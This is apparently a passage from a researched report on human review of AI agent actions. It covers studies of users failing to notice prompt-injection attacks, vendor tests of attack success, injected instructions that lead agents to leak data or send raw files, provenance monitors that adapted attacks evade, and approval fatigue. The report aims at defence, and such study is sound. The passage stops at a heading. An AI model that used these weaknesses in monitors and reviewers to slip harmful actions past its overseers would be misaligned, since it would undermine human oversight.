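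After the tasks, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output, and counted anyone who answered "yes" or "unsure" as having perceived the attack. They also asked an open question about what had happened, and counted only a correct description of the attack as identification. Among participants who had seen only a general warning at the start, 8.6% perceived the attack and 2.7% identified it.

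The gap matters because the two groups would probably behave differently. Someone who finds a cover letter strangely clumsy may ask for another draft and keep working with a compromised agent, while someone who realises that the agent has been following instructions hidden in a document can stop the session and check what else the agent did. A vague suspicion might still lead a reviewer to refuse a doubtful action, so 2.7% may understate useful attention. But 8.6% could overstate it, because every task contained an attack, so the study can't show how often people would report something odd about an agent that was working properly. Neither figure shows how often reviewers would catch an attack, since the participants weren't deciding whether to allow or refuse an action.

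Li and colleagues describe the 8.6% as a share of participants, but their numbers fit only if it is a share of completed tasks. Their tables put 183 people in the group with the general warning. At three tasks each, they completed 549 tasks; 47 of those would be 8.6%, and 15 would be 2.7%. Across all three groups, 85 of the 303 participants (28%) noticed something at least once. This is less dramatic than the paper's headline result, but most people still worked through three attacks in a row and reported nothing unusual.

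#### Experts did no better

Nearly nine in ten participants had a university degree, about half used AI models every day, and 75.3% felt confident that they could spot problems with AI. But the more confident participants did no better at noticing attacks. They perceived 8.04% of them, compared with 8.89% for participants with lower confidence, a difference well within chance.

Among people given the general warning, those with advanced computing expertise noticed slightly fewer attacks than everyone else (6.8% against 9.6%). When the agent recommended a malicious software package, none of these experts noticed, compared with 8.1% of the others. The researchers call this the "expert's paradox" and suggest that experts judge the quality of the agent's output but take for granted the process that produced it.

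The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for a paradox is thin. If the rates are shares of tasks, the overall comparison is 14 of 207 against 33 of 342, and that gap could easily arise by chance. The result for education is stronger. People with a master's degree or doctorate perceived 4.64% of attacks, compared with 10.68% for people with less education. But a degree is not the same as expertise in the task, and the researchers leave open whether doctors or personnel managers would show the same pattern in their own fields. Technical knowledge gave no visible protection in the study, which is bad news for any company that relies on its engineers to recognise a compromised agent.

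People who trusted the agent less during the task noticed more often (23.19% against 7.02%). Li and colleagues take this as evidence for a sceptical "security mindset". The causation may partly run the other way, because a person who has just seen something suspicious will report less trust.

#### What warnings achieved

The researchers compared three kinds of warning. One group saw a general notice at the start, and only 24% remembered it. A second group saw a small reminder beside each of the agent's responses and perceived 20% of attacks. When the agent produced suspicious output, an alert interrupted the third group, who had to acknowledge it before continuing. The alert raised the share of attacks perceived to 25% and the share correctly identified to 17.2%.

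The interrupting alert clearly worked better than the notice, but people still reported nothing unusual in three-quarters of the tasks, even after the software had stopped them and pointed to a problem. The benefit depended heavily on the task, as these four scenarios show.

| Task | What the attack did | Perceived with the notice | Perceived with the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a cover letter | Lowered the quality of the letter | 6.3% | 40% |
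| Answer a question from web sources | Disabled the search tool | 9.8% | 50% |
| Choose a means of travel | Inflated a competitor's price | 7.9% | 15% |
| Answer email | Leaked information in a reply, then deleted it | 9.3% | 15% |

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking. A participant can reread a cover letter in a minute, but has to compare itineraries or go through a mailbox to confirm the other two attacks. The figures fit this explanation, although each percentage for the alert probably rests on only about 20 attempts. The group sizes are also inconsistent, with 101, 103 and 99 people in the text but 183, 60 and 60 in the tables. The overall rates match only the tables, and the paper doesn't explain why random assignment into balanced groups would produce such uneven sizes, which weakens the comparison between warnings.

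Participants who saw reminders or alerts and still missed the attack often trusted the agent more afterwards. One said the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety". They seem to have taken the warning as a sign that the system was well guarded rather than as a reason to check. Such alerts also require software that recognises suspicious output, and an attacker will try to produce output that looks normal.

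### How well current agents resist

If people rarely notice a compromised agent, safety depends largely on how often the attack succeeds against the model. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, measured this in July 2026. Anthropic, which made the products that performed best, commissioned the evaluation and published it in its case for auto mode. The testers wrote 72 scenarios, kept them from Anthropic, and ran each one 10 times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as leaked data, fraud or stolen login details.

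| Model and setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% |
| Latest Claude models, bypass mode (average) | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex with full access | 19.03% |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the percentages correspond to about 42 and 137 successes in 720 attempts. Auto-review, a Codex permission mode that stops short of full access, thus prevented roughly two-thirds of the attacks that worked without it. The test couldn't show a comparable benefit for auto mode, because the Claude models resisted almost every attack even in bypass mode. If the average covers the same three models, 0.09% is about two successes in 2,160 attempts. The result is strong evidence that the models resist these attacks, but weak evidence that auto mode, the setting Anthropic was promoting, adds protection.

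No successes in 720 attempts doesn't mean the risk is zero. If every attempt were independent, a true success rate of about 0.4% would still produce no successes one time in twenty. But the ten runs of each scenario resemble one another. If the 72 scenarios are the more realistic unit, the same reasoning allows for a success rate of about 4% across attacks of this type.

The testers tuned the attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that doesn't appear in the results, so none of the models compared faced attacks adapted to it. This probably didn't favour the newer Claude models, since an attack tuned on one model might carry over to its close relatives. But a determined attacker would tune the attack on the model the victim uses, and the evaluation doesn't measure how well the models resist such attacks.

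It also left out some protection that customers may have. Both products ran with a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built instead of the extensions that Anthropic and OpenAI supply, so any safeguards in those extensions were not tested. Anthropic says the results should therefore count as a measurement of the underlying model. The omission could matter more for OpenAI, whose models did worse on tasks that involved operating a browser. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the figures, and the new version could change its result.

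The evaluation had no human reviewers either, so it doesn't show how many of the 42 or so attacks that got past Auto-review would have been stopped by a person. The HAT-Lab results give little reason to expect that many users would have noticed them.

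## What an approval request leaves out

The HAT-Lab participants never had to allow or refuse an action. A reviewer who receives an approval request might do better, but only if the request contains the facts the decision depends on (the second factor in the product). Requests often omit these facts, so a reviewer can read every word and still allow a harmful action. A short command can start a script without revealing what the script does. The request can paraphrase the action instead of showing it. The decisive fact can also lie in something the agent did ten steps earlier.

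### Commands that hide their effects

Zhong and colleagues found 31 reports of uninformative approval requests. One involved a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks like an ordinary installation step but can run any code in that file. The researchers also imagine a programmer whose project includes a compromised component. She sees a routine build command, and nothing on the screen indicates that the build will also read the key she uses to log in to other computers.

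Even a careful reviewer can't always check a command by reading its script. In the researchers' 11 tasks with hidden side effects, three commands ran a single readable script, five led through two or more files, and three started a compiled program whose source code wasn't available. With only their usual safeguards, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot each let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. Codex asked to run the commands outside its sandbox, but the researchers didn't count this as protection because its requests named the commands and not their effects. A program answered the requests, so the test shows what they contained but not how people would have decided.

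The software can instead ask the user to approve a command's effect. In the researchers' file system, the build starts without a request and pauses when a program tries to read the login key. The user then sees which file the program is trying to access and what it would do with it. One answer can cover that file for every command that uses it, which helps explain why Claude Code needed the user's input 0.4 times per routine task with the file system and 0.9 times without it. In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to network traffic. Their software runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, records the command's requests to the operating system, and holds back outgoing data until it has checked every step against a set of rules.

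### Descriptions in place of actions

Agent products differ widely in what they show a reviewer. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 products as they stood in April 2026, 15 of which could stop for approval. By default, ChatGPT Actions, which connects ChatGPT to outside services, and Manus, a general-purpose agent, asked little more than whether to allow the action. Claude Code showed the text of shell commands and, for file edits, a comparison of the old and new versions. Devin, another coding agent, asked users to approve an abstract plan. Wang and colleagues point out that the most informative displays were for file edits and plans, whereas most requests in these products concerned a single command and showed it on one line.

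A plain-language description is easier to read than a command, but the agent often writes it. Suppose the agent has wrongly inferred that `old_exports` duplicates another folder. A request that reads "Remove duplicate exports" will repeat the mistake, and the researcher will have no reason to question it, whereas the raw command would at least name the folder. A description can also omit a detail that the agent treated as unimportant, such as an extra recipient on an email.

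People's reading habits make such omissions more serious. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a later survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission. About 32% said they check the file that a request names, and 25% said they focus on the command or title. One interviewee had approved an action that turned out not to do what they expected. These are self-reports, but they suggest that many reviewers rely on labels. An agent usually names the files it creates, so a file's name is weak evidence of its contents.

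### When the decisive fact lies in an earlier step

Even an exact and complete display of the pending action can leave out the reason to refuse it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from accounting. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the company's external auditor. The agent reads a supplier's note that contains an indirect prompt injection, copies the raw invoice rows into a new file called `report.csv`, and asks for approval to send that file to the auditor.

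Every part of the request looks correct. The user has permitted the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and `report.csv` is a sensible name for a file of totals. To refuse the request for the right reason, the user has to know that the agent built the file from raw rows, which isn't in the request, and connect that fact with the restriction at the start of the task.

Hossain and colleagues distinguish two kinds of violation. A local violation is evident from the proposed call and its arguments, such as an attempt to send the invoices to a prohibited recipient. A cumulative violation, as in the invoice example, is evident only from the earlier steps. Displaying the recipient more clearly would help a reviewer with local violations, but not with the auditor's file.

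Rules that check one call at a time have the same weakness. A rule allowing email only to the auditor would have let the raw rows through. Other researchers have described the problem independently. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) proposes checking each step against its own rules and then checking the whole sequence, because a workflow can break a policy even if every step complies. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) argues that what matters is whether the whole chain of data processing is permissible, not whether a single database query is.

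Even without the attacker in this example, a model that misunderstood "summary totals" could build the same file and make the same request.

### Tracing a file's ancestry

Software can detect such cases if it records where each file came from. This record has to come from the software that carries out the tool calls rather than from the agent, since a model that misunderstood the task may also describe the file wrongly. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), which presents an open-source research assistant, describes a simple version. Each tool call adds one line to a log, listing the tool, its inputs, the time, and the files it read and wrote. The log also stores a fingerprint of each file's contents so that later changes can be detected. The software never alters old lines.

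From such a record, a monitor can work out a file's ancestry, meaning all the material that may have contributed to it. Hossain and colleagues use a cautious rule. When an action reads some inputs and writes a new file, the file keeps the ancestry of every input:

ancestry(new file) ⊇ ancestry(input 1) ∪ … ∪ ancestry(input k)

The symbol ∪ combines the sets, and ⊇ means that the new file's ancestry contains at least everything in the combined set. If the agent copies raw rows into `draft.csv` and then copies that file to `report.csv`, the raw rows remain in the ancestry of both. When the agent asks to send `report.csv`, the monitor compares the proposed transfer with the user's restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". It returns "unknown" when the record is incomplete, so that missing evidence isn't treated as proof of safety.

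Sistla and colleagues show why the history matters even when the command stays the same. In their example, an agent may upload a harmless status report to an outside website but must not upload the company's inventory. The software allows the agent to upload the report. The agent then copies the inventory over the report and runs the same upload command again. This time the software blocks the upload, because the copying transferred the inventory's "sensitive" label to the report. A rule based only on the command would have to allow both uploads or block both.

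A cautious record causes false alarms. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Sistla and colleagues' software treats the second file as containing the first, even when the script copied nothing. In the invoice task, a file of genuine totals is also derived from the raw rows, so a monitor that tracked only where a file's data came from would flag the file the user wanted to send. The monitor also has to record what the agent did with the rows, which is why Hossain and colleagues' monitor records operations as well as inputs.

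False alarms may be tolerable in practice. On two collections of realistic coding tasks, Sistla and colleagues' software wrongly blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. It blocked every attack within its scope, but the collections also included attacks outside it. Some passed through databases or background programs that the software couldn't trace in detail, although it can block all contact with them. Others broke no rule about files or data flows.

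None of the 21 products that Wang and colleagues examined let users label data by its source and then tracked those labels. The researchers suspect that the effort of labelling isn't the main obstacle, because products haven't adopted the less demanding versions either. They suggest instead that people don't naturally think of data sources as something to trust or distrust, though they readily judge whether an action is risky. If that is right, telling reviewers what the pending action would do with the data may work better than showing them labels.

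### Four ways of showing the same request

Hossain and colleagues tested this with an interface they call the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It quotes the user's original restriction and shows the exact tool, file and recipient. A short statement above the buttons connects the pending action with the earlier steps. For the invoices, the reviewer reads that the agent built the attachment from raw rows and that sending it would transfer those rows to the auditor. The interface doesn't label this a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the statement with the restriction. It also highlights the relevant earlier steps, which the reviewer can open to check the statement.

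The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. After two practice rounds, every participant judged 12 proposed actions, half of them harmful, for a total of 960 decisions. The scenarios covered email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, with workflows of up to 12 steps. Two-thirds of the harmful proposals were cumulative violations, and the rest were local violations.

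| Interface | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional request with a short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The same, with the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact arguments, the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

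Harmful approvals fell from 66 of 120 decisions with the conventional request to 39 of 120 with the time-ordered log and 29 of 120 with the ledger. Most of the improvement therefore came with the additional information in the log. The median decision with the log also took more than twice as long as with the conventional request.

The log and the ledger contained identical facts, so comparing them tests whether arranging the facts around the consequence helps. The evidence that it does is weak. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, the researchers estimate that the ledger reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% credible interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. People with the ledger answered comprehension questions somewhat more accurately (81.7% against 76.7%), but the interval for that difference also includes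 zero. The clearest difference was in time. The ledger saved about 5 seconds per decision, though that interval almost reaches zero.

The ledger also showed no benefit for harmful actions that depended on a connection across several steps, where it might have been most useful. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such actions with the log and the same number with the ledger. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one statement may be too compressed when data has passed through several files, and that a diagram or a step-by-step derivation might work better. However, 30 decisions per interface are too few to rule out a difference in either direction. Across all cumulative violations, reviewers approved 29 of 80 with the log and 22 of 80 with the ledger, so the ledger may still help with simpler cases.

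The results from the first two interfaces probably understate how well real reviewers would do. Those interfaces didn't display the user's restriction, and the participants hadn't written it themselves. Someone who had typed "summary totals only" an hour earlier might remember it. The log interface added both the restriction and the history, so the study can't show how much each contributed. If most of the improvement came from displaying the restriction, a product could get much of the benefit by quoting the user's own words in the request, which is far easier than tracing every file.

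In another respect, the study probably overstates how well reviewers perform. Half of the proposals were harmful, which gave reviewers good reason to look closely. Harmful requests are presumably much rarer in ordinary work, so a larger share of refusals would block harmless requests. If 10 out of 1,000 requests were harmful and reviewers decided as they did with the ledger, they would refuse about 8 of the harmful requests and about 140 of the 990 harmless ones. The researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

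### Whether a monitor can find the connection

Participants saw correct statements, but in a real product a monitor has to produce them. Hossain and colleagues tested their monitor without human reviewers on 120 points where an agent was about to break the user's restriction and 120 matching points where it wasn't. The monitor detected 107 of the violations (89.2%), missed 7, and returned "unknown" for 6. On the harmless actions, it raised 5 false alarms and returned "unknown" twice. Cumulative violations were harder for the monitor to detect too. It detected 86.2% of them, compared with 95.0% of local ones.

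The researchers then let the monitor block actions directly. They tested two agents, built on the small models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, in 120 malicious runs each. When every action went ahead, the Llama agent carried out an unauthorised action in 43.3% of the runs. When the monitor blocked violations and unknowns, the rate fell to 5.0%. For the Qwen agent, it fell from 48.3% to 5.8%. With blocking, each agent completed only 4 fewer harmless tasks out of 120.

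The researchers removed parts of the monitor one at a time to see which mattered. Without the links between files, detection of cumulative violations fell from 86.2% to 60.0%. Without any memory of earlier steps, it fell to 20.0%. When the monitor no longer compared actions with the user's restriction, it detected 37.5% and raised three times as many false alarms. A general warning about sensitive files is thus a poor substitute for checking actions against the user's restriction.

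These results depend on a complete record. When the researchers withheld part of it, detection of cumulative violations fell to 63.8%. Agents also completed only 76.7% of the harmless tasks, because the software blocked everything it couldn't judge. Business software often involves outside services that don't report which data they used, so incomplete records may be common. The tests also used scripted variants of 24 attack patterns. Detection of cumulative violations fell to 75.0% against attacks adapted to evade the monitor, and an attacker who could keep adjusting might evade it more often.

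An imperfect monitor could also cancel the ledger's advantage for reviewers. In the user study, people refused 64% of cumulative violations with the plain log and 72.5% with the ledger. If a monitor finds 86.2% of these violations, and reviewers refuse 72.5% of the ones it finds and none of the ones it misses, they stop about 63%, no more than with the log. This estimate is pessimistic, because reviewers could still spot a missed violation in the history the ledger displays. It also combines results from different sets of scenarios. But a reviewer who sees a reassuring statement may well stop looking, and Hossain and colleagues haven't yet tested what people do when the statement is wrong.

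One proposal is for the software to block the violations it can establish and send a person the cases where it can't tell, with an explanation of which evidence is missing. Reviewers would then receive fewer requests, and mostly ones where their judgment could help. However, the tests did not measure how well people would decide these uncertain cases, because the software blocked them too.

### Binding approval to the exact action

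The action a person approves can also differ from the action that runs. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) found this weakness in four of the eight agent runtimes they could test for it. The remedy is to bind each approval to the call's exact arguments, such as the recipient, the attachment and the amount, and to ask for approval again if any of them changes.

Payment services in the European Union already work this way. For remote payments, the technical standards require the bank to show the payer the amount and the payee, and to link the approval code to both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid, so a customer's approval of €50 to a bookshop can't be used to send €500 to the bookshop or €50 to anyone else.

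For an agent, the simplest method is to store the complete call when the approval request goes out. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design for business software that saves the tool's name and parameters in a snapshot, suspends the action, and resumes from the snapshot after approval. The agent can do other work in the meantime, but it can't revise the suspended call.

Kodathala and colleagues place the approval step on a separate machine that the agent can't reach. That machine converts the agent's tool call into a standard form and generates the approval request from it, so the user sees the actual arguments. Any explanation by the agent appears in a separate box marked as untrusted. When the user approves, her phone signs a digital fingerprint of the call, which would change if any detail of the call changed. The machine then executes only the stored call, and the approval expires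 after one use.

To test the display, the researchers had 15 language models answer the requests in place of people. The models caught 30% of the attacks when they saw the agent's own description and 98% when they saw a request generated from the call itself. They also refused 16% of harmless actions that resembled attacks, mostly because of a placeholder in the test material. The study doesn't show how much the better display would help human reviewers. Signing on a second device added no measurable benefit beyond a trustworthy request on the user's own computer, which suggests that the content of the request matters more than which device the user approves it on.

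An approval bound to exact arguments can miss a change in a file's contents. In Sistla and colleagues' example, both uploads had identical arguments and only the contents of the file had changed. An approval that covers the file's name but not a fingerprint of the file would therefore remain valid for the wrong contents. The same problem arises when the agent edits a script after the user has read it. Binding also can't correct a bad decision. If the user approves `report.csv` without knowing that it contains raw rows, the auditor will still receive them.

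Designers also have to decide which changes should void an approval. A new recipient should, but a new timestamp in the file's header probably shouldn't. A system that requires new approval for both will send its reviewers many more requests.

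## Why reviewers stop reading approval requests

A complete and accurate request doesn't help if the reviewer doesn't read it. Suppose the software asks the researcher for approval to delete `old_exports`, with a note that the folder holds the only copy of last year's survey data. It is the fortieth request of the afternoon, the other thirty-nine were harmless, and she presses "allow" while thinking about her chart. Her attention determines the third factor in the product, the chance that a reviewer notices what the request shows.

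Developers call the problem approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity regard it as a core vulnerability of approving actions one at a time. Psychologists and security researchers had already described several ways in which attention fails, and despite the name, a break wouldn't fix all of them.

### What earlier research found about attention

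Habituation means responding less to something that keeps recurring without consequence. Security researchers have seen it with browser warnings about suspicious sites. In a review of this work, Salerno and colleagues cite evidence that people pay less attention to a warning after seeing it repeatedly, and that its presentation affects how they respond. Studies of Android app permissions found that users paid limited attention to the requests and often didn't understand them.

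These findings probably carry over to agents, where conditions may be worse. A browser shows a warning because it has detected something suspicious, whereas many approval requests appear only because no rule covered the command, so users learn to ignore them more easily. Approval requests can also be far more frequent. Zhong and colleagues note that people who turn on bypass mode would otherwise face hundreds of them per session. An Android permission covers a fixed resource, such as the camera, while an agent may request approval for a command it has just written, so the user has to judge both what the command does and whether it fits the task.

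Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Automation complacency is the related failure to check a system that usually works. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and explained both effects in terms of attention. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. People who use agents are normally in this situation, because they delegate work largely so that they can do something else.

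An approval request is also a suggestion, because the agent has already chosen the action and the person only decides whether to object. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that people agree more readily with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own. The researcher, for example, had no opinion about `old_exports` until the request proposed deleting it.

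Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens, declines quickly. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about chemical plants and aircraft cockpits where machines had taken over routine control. Citing Mackworth's vigilance studies (1950), she stated that even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to monitor for unlikely faults because people can't.

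The half-hour limit applies most directly to live watching. Approval requests avoid part of the problem because the agent can't continue until someone answers, but reviewers can answer without paying attention. Pressing "allow" takes even less thought than writing down instrument readings, which plant managers made operators do to keep them alert. Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

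#### Rare targets

People also miss things because those things are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner first reported this in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005). Their practical concern was missed knives in luggage and tumours in breast X-rays. For *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe later tested specialists who read such X-rays. The specialists missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary clinical conditions, where cancer is rare, but 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common. The cancers were no easier to see in the second set, so the specialists must have searched or judged differently.

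The effect can be much larger. In Airport Scanner, a smartphone game, players search luggage for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players spotted those 30 items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. The underlying paper, *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, draws on millions of searches, so chance can't explain the gap.

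These experiments tested visual search rather than reading, so their percentages don't apply to approval requests, but reviewers of those requests are also looking for something rare. If 2 in 1,000 requests are dangerous, a reviewer who assumes every request is harmless will be right 99.8% of the time. Dangerous requests also come in many forms, such as a deletion, an upload or a password change, and each form is rarer than the total. Some misses in search experiments seem to come from answering too fast, since people can catch them when allowed to correct their last answer. An approved command may run before the reviewer can correct the approval.

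### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

In a study it published in August 2026, Anthropic measured how often people refuse a dangerous request from an AI agent. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked with the agent in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew that it was a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered.

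Partway through each tester's session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester allowed it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Sampling error alone would put the true refusal rate for similar testers between roughly 12% and 16%. Refusals became rarer as the sessions went on, falling from about 17% among testers who saw the command early to about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

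The overall rate of 13.6% is much closer to the early rate than to the late one. If no group did better than 17%, at most about three in ten testers were in the late group. A reviewer who handles hundreds of requests in a working day could therefore average less than 13.6%, if the late rate holds outside the study.

Because of this decline, asking for approval more often can protect less. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches the same conclusion using a model of a reviewer whose attention wears out. Anthropic's two rates give a rough illustration. If the software asked about only half of the dangerous actions and reviewers still stopped 17% of those, they would stop 8.5% of all dangerous actions. If it asked about all of them and the reviewers' rate fell to 5%, they would stop 5%, though either result would be a weak safeguard.

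### How far the result reaches

The testers had nothing of their own to lose. Someone who knows she is using a practice machine may allow a destructive command that she would refuse on her own laptop, so the study may underestimate how careful people are at work. On the other hand, people tend to try harder when they know they are being evaluated, and the command was clearly dangerous, unlike many of the harmful requests described earlier. We can't tell from the study which of these effects is stronger. But even if the real catch rate were three times the study's, about six in ten dangerous requests would get through.

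The decline from 17% to 5% may not mean that testers paid less attention as requests accumulated. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Testers who reached 50 requests may have been those who clicked fastest, or those whose tasks produced many dull requests. Anthropic's article doesn't state whether the command appeared at a random point or how many testers were in each group. The decline is what psychologists would predict from habituation, but a better test would show the same person several dangerous requests at random points.

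The article also doesn't report how often the testers refused ordinary requests. In normal use, people refuse about 3% of all requests. If the testers refused harmless commands at that rate, they were barely more likely to refuse a dangerous one late in a session, when 5% did. In that case, some of the 5% may have refused without recognizing the danger.

Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, because it supports the case for auto mode. The article doesn't list the commands or break down the results by the testers' experience, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. The study also describes typical reviewers rather than careful ones. In an earlier article, Anthropic conceded that auto mode is arguably worse for someone who already checks every action carefully.

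People did much better in an independent experiment with easier conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. One group of 34 had to allow or refuse each of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. They blocked 59.6% of these excessive actions and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

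The gap between 59.6% and 13.6% doesn't mean that laypeople are better reviewers than professional testers, because the conditions in Yan's study made reviewing easier. More than a third of the actions were out of bounds, so there was no rarity effect to overcome. The requests were in plain language, and participants finished in about 11 minutes on average, which left little time for fatigue. The unwanted actions also varied in how much harm they could do. Thirty of the 34 participants allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, which carried little risk, but only 7 allowed a public post announcing that the user was travelling. They were evidently reading the requests and weighing the consequences.

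Yan's study also suggests that fewer requests may not bring more attention. A second group of 35 people first set rules for four kinds of action (spending, sending, deleting and reading private information), choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then received an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, but they approved 66.8% of requests for unwanted actions, compared with 40.3% in the first group.

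Selection could explain part of the difference, because people who had chosen "never" no longer saw those requests, but it can't explain all of it. For example, 19 of the 31 people in the second group who saw a request to buy a $25 airport lounge pass approved it. Even if the four who didn't see it would all have refused, the approval rate would be 54%, against 32% in the first group. Perhaps setting rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. The groups were small, and Yan assigned some late recruits only to the rule-setting group, so the finding needs to be replicated.

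### What an approval rate reveals

Anthropic infers from the 97% approval rate for individual requests (93% in an earlier article) that many users approve requests by reflex. The approval rate is poor evidence for this, though the experiment suggests it may be true.

Suppose 2 of every 1,000 requests are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses those 2 and allows the other 998, so her approval rate is 99.8%, which is higher than the 97% that supposedly shows carelessness. A reviewer who never looks approves 100%, so the approval rates for perfect oversight and no oversight differ by only 0.2 percentage points.

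The general relation is

refusal rate = d × c + (1 − d) × f

where d is the share of requests that are dangerous, c is the catch rate, and f is the share of harmless requests that the reviewer refuses. The approval rate is 1 minus the refusal rate. When d is very small, the catch rate hardly affects the result, and the approval rate mostly reflects how often people refuse harmless requests. They may do so because they want a different approach, or because they don't understand the command.

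| Reviewer, over 1,000 requests of which 2 are dangerous | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 2 | 0 | 99.8% | 100% |
| Never looks | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Refuses only what is inconvenient | 0 | 30 | 97% | 0% |
| Careful, and also particular about methods | 2 | 28 | 97% | 100% |

The last two reviewers have the same approval rate, but one stops every dangerous action and the other stops none. Anthropic's 97% approval rate is therefore compatible with reviewers stopping anywhere from 0% to 100% of dangerous actions, unless more than 3% of requests are dangerous, in which case they must be missing some. The rise from 93% to 97% may have happened because users became less careful or because agents proposed fewer bad commands.

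The 39% rejection rate for plans is somewhat more informative, because it shows that users don't automatically approve every request. Users see a plan before the work starts, while they are still thinking about the task, and it concerns choices they probably have opinions about, so habituation and competing tasks are less of a problem. But the formula applies to plans too, and Anthropic's figures include no catch rate for them. People can also rely on plans too much. Mitchell and colleagues cite interviews in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

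To measure how well reviewers notice danger, an organisation has to know which requests were dangerous and count how many of those were refused. Ordinary logs rarely contain that information. At 50 requests per working day, with 2 in every 1,000 dangerous, a reviewer would see about 25 dangerous requests a year, all unlabelled. Anthropic therefore inserted a command it knew was dangerous, and an organisation would need to plant test requests to learn what share of dangerous ones its own reviewers catch.

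### Habit, time pressure and trust

Logs also don't record why someone approved a request. Salerno and colleagues asked software practitioners about this in interviews and a survey. About 48% of survey respondents said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. On another question, 70% said they pay close attention to permissions. The gap between 48% and 70% is a reason to be cautious about self-reports, especially since most of Anthropic's testers allowed a clearly dangerous command.

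Reviewers can stop reading requests out of habit, which develops through repetition. One interviewee was quite concerned about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. In the survey, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues point out that the true share may be higher, because people can stop reading without deciding to. A habit of approving also has little to do with whether the next request deserves approval. A request that looks different may break the habit, and 63.6% said they check unexpected requests more carefully. That helps only if the dangerous request looks unusual, but it can look as ordinary as `python3 setup.py`.

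People under time pressure may skip requests knowingly. One practitioner with three hours to deliver some code described reading nothing, testing the result afterwards and shipping it if it worked. Redesigning the requests wouldn't help this person much. An employer who wants them read has to allow time for reading, or accept that the deadline has removed the safeguard. The pressure can also come from wanting the agent to save time. Another interviewee said that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of being faster.

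Some reviewers read less closely because they trust the agent or its surroundings. About 32% of respondents said they watch less closely once an agent has performed reliably, and 57% said they are more likely to grant permission to a tool or vendor they trust. This can be reasonable. Several interviewees relaxed because the agent worked in a sandbox, which limits the damage it can do. A good record is weaker evidence of safety, because serious mistakes are rare. If an agent has made 500 requests and none was dangerous, the true rate of dangerous requests could still be about 0.6%, three times the 2 in 1,000 assumed above. And if the user only skimmed those requests, some may have been dangerous without her noticing any damage.

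The three causes can't be ranked from the survey because the percentages measure different things, and more than one cause probably influenced many people. The distinction still matters for products that learn from past approvals, because someone who allows the same kind of command twenty times may trust it or may have been in a hurry each time. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise vendors not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference. Otherwise, the software could permanently allow commands that someone approved only because they were tired.

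The Singapore Consensus cites Google DeepMind's warning that an attacker could also deliberately wear reviewers down with requests, or present harmless-looking summaries to people inclined to accept them.

### When people check and still miss the problem

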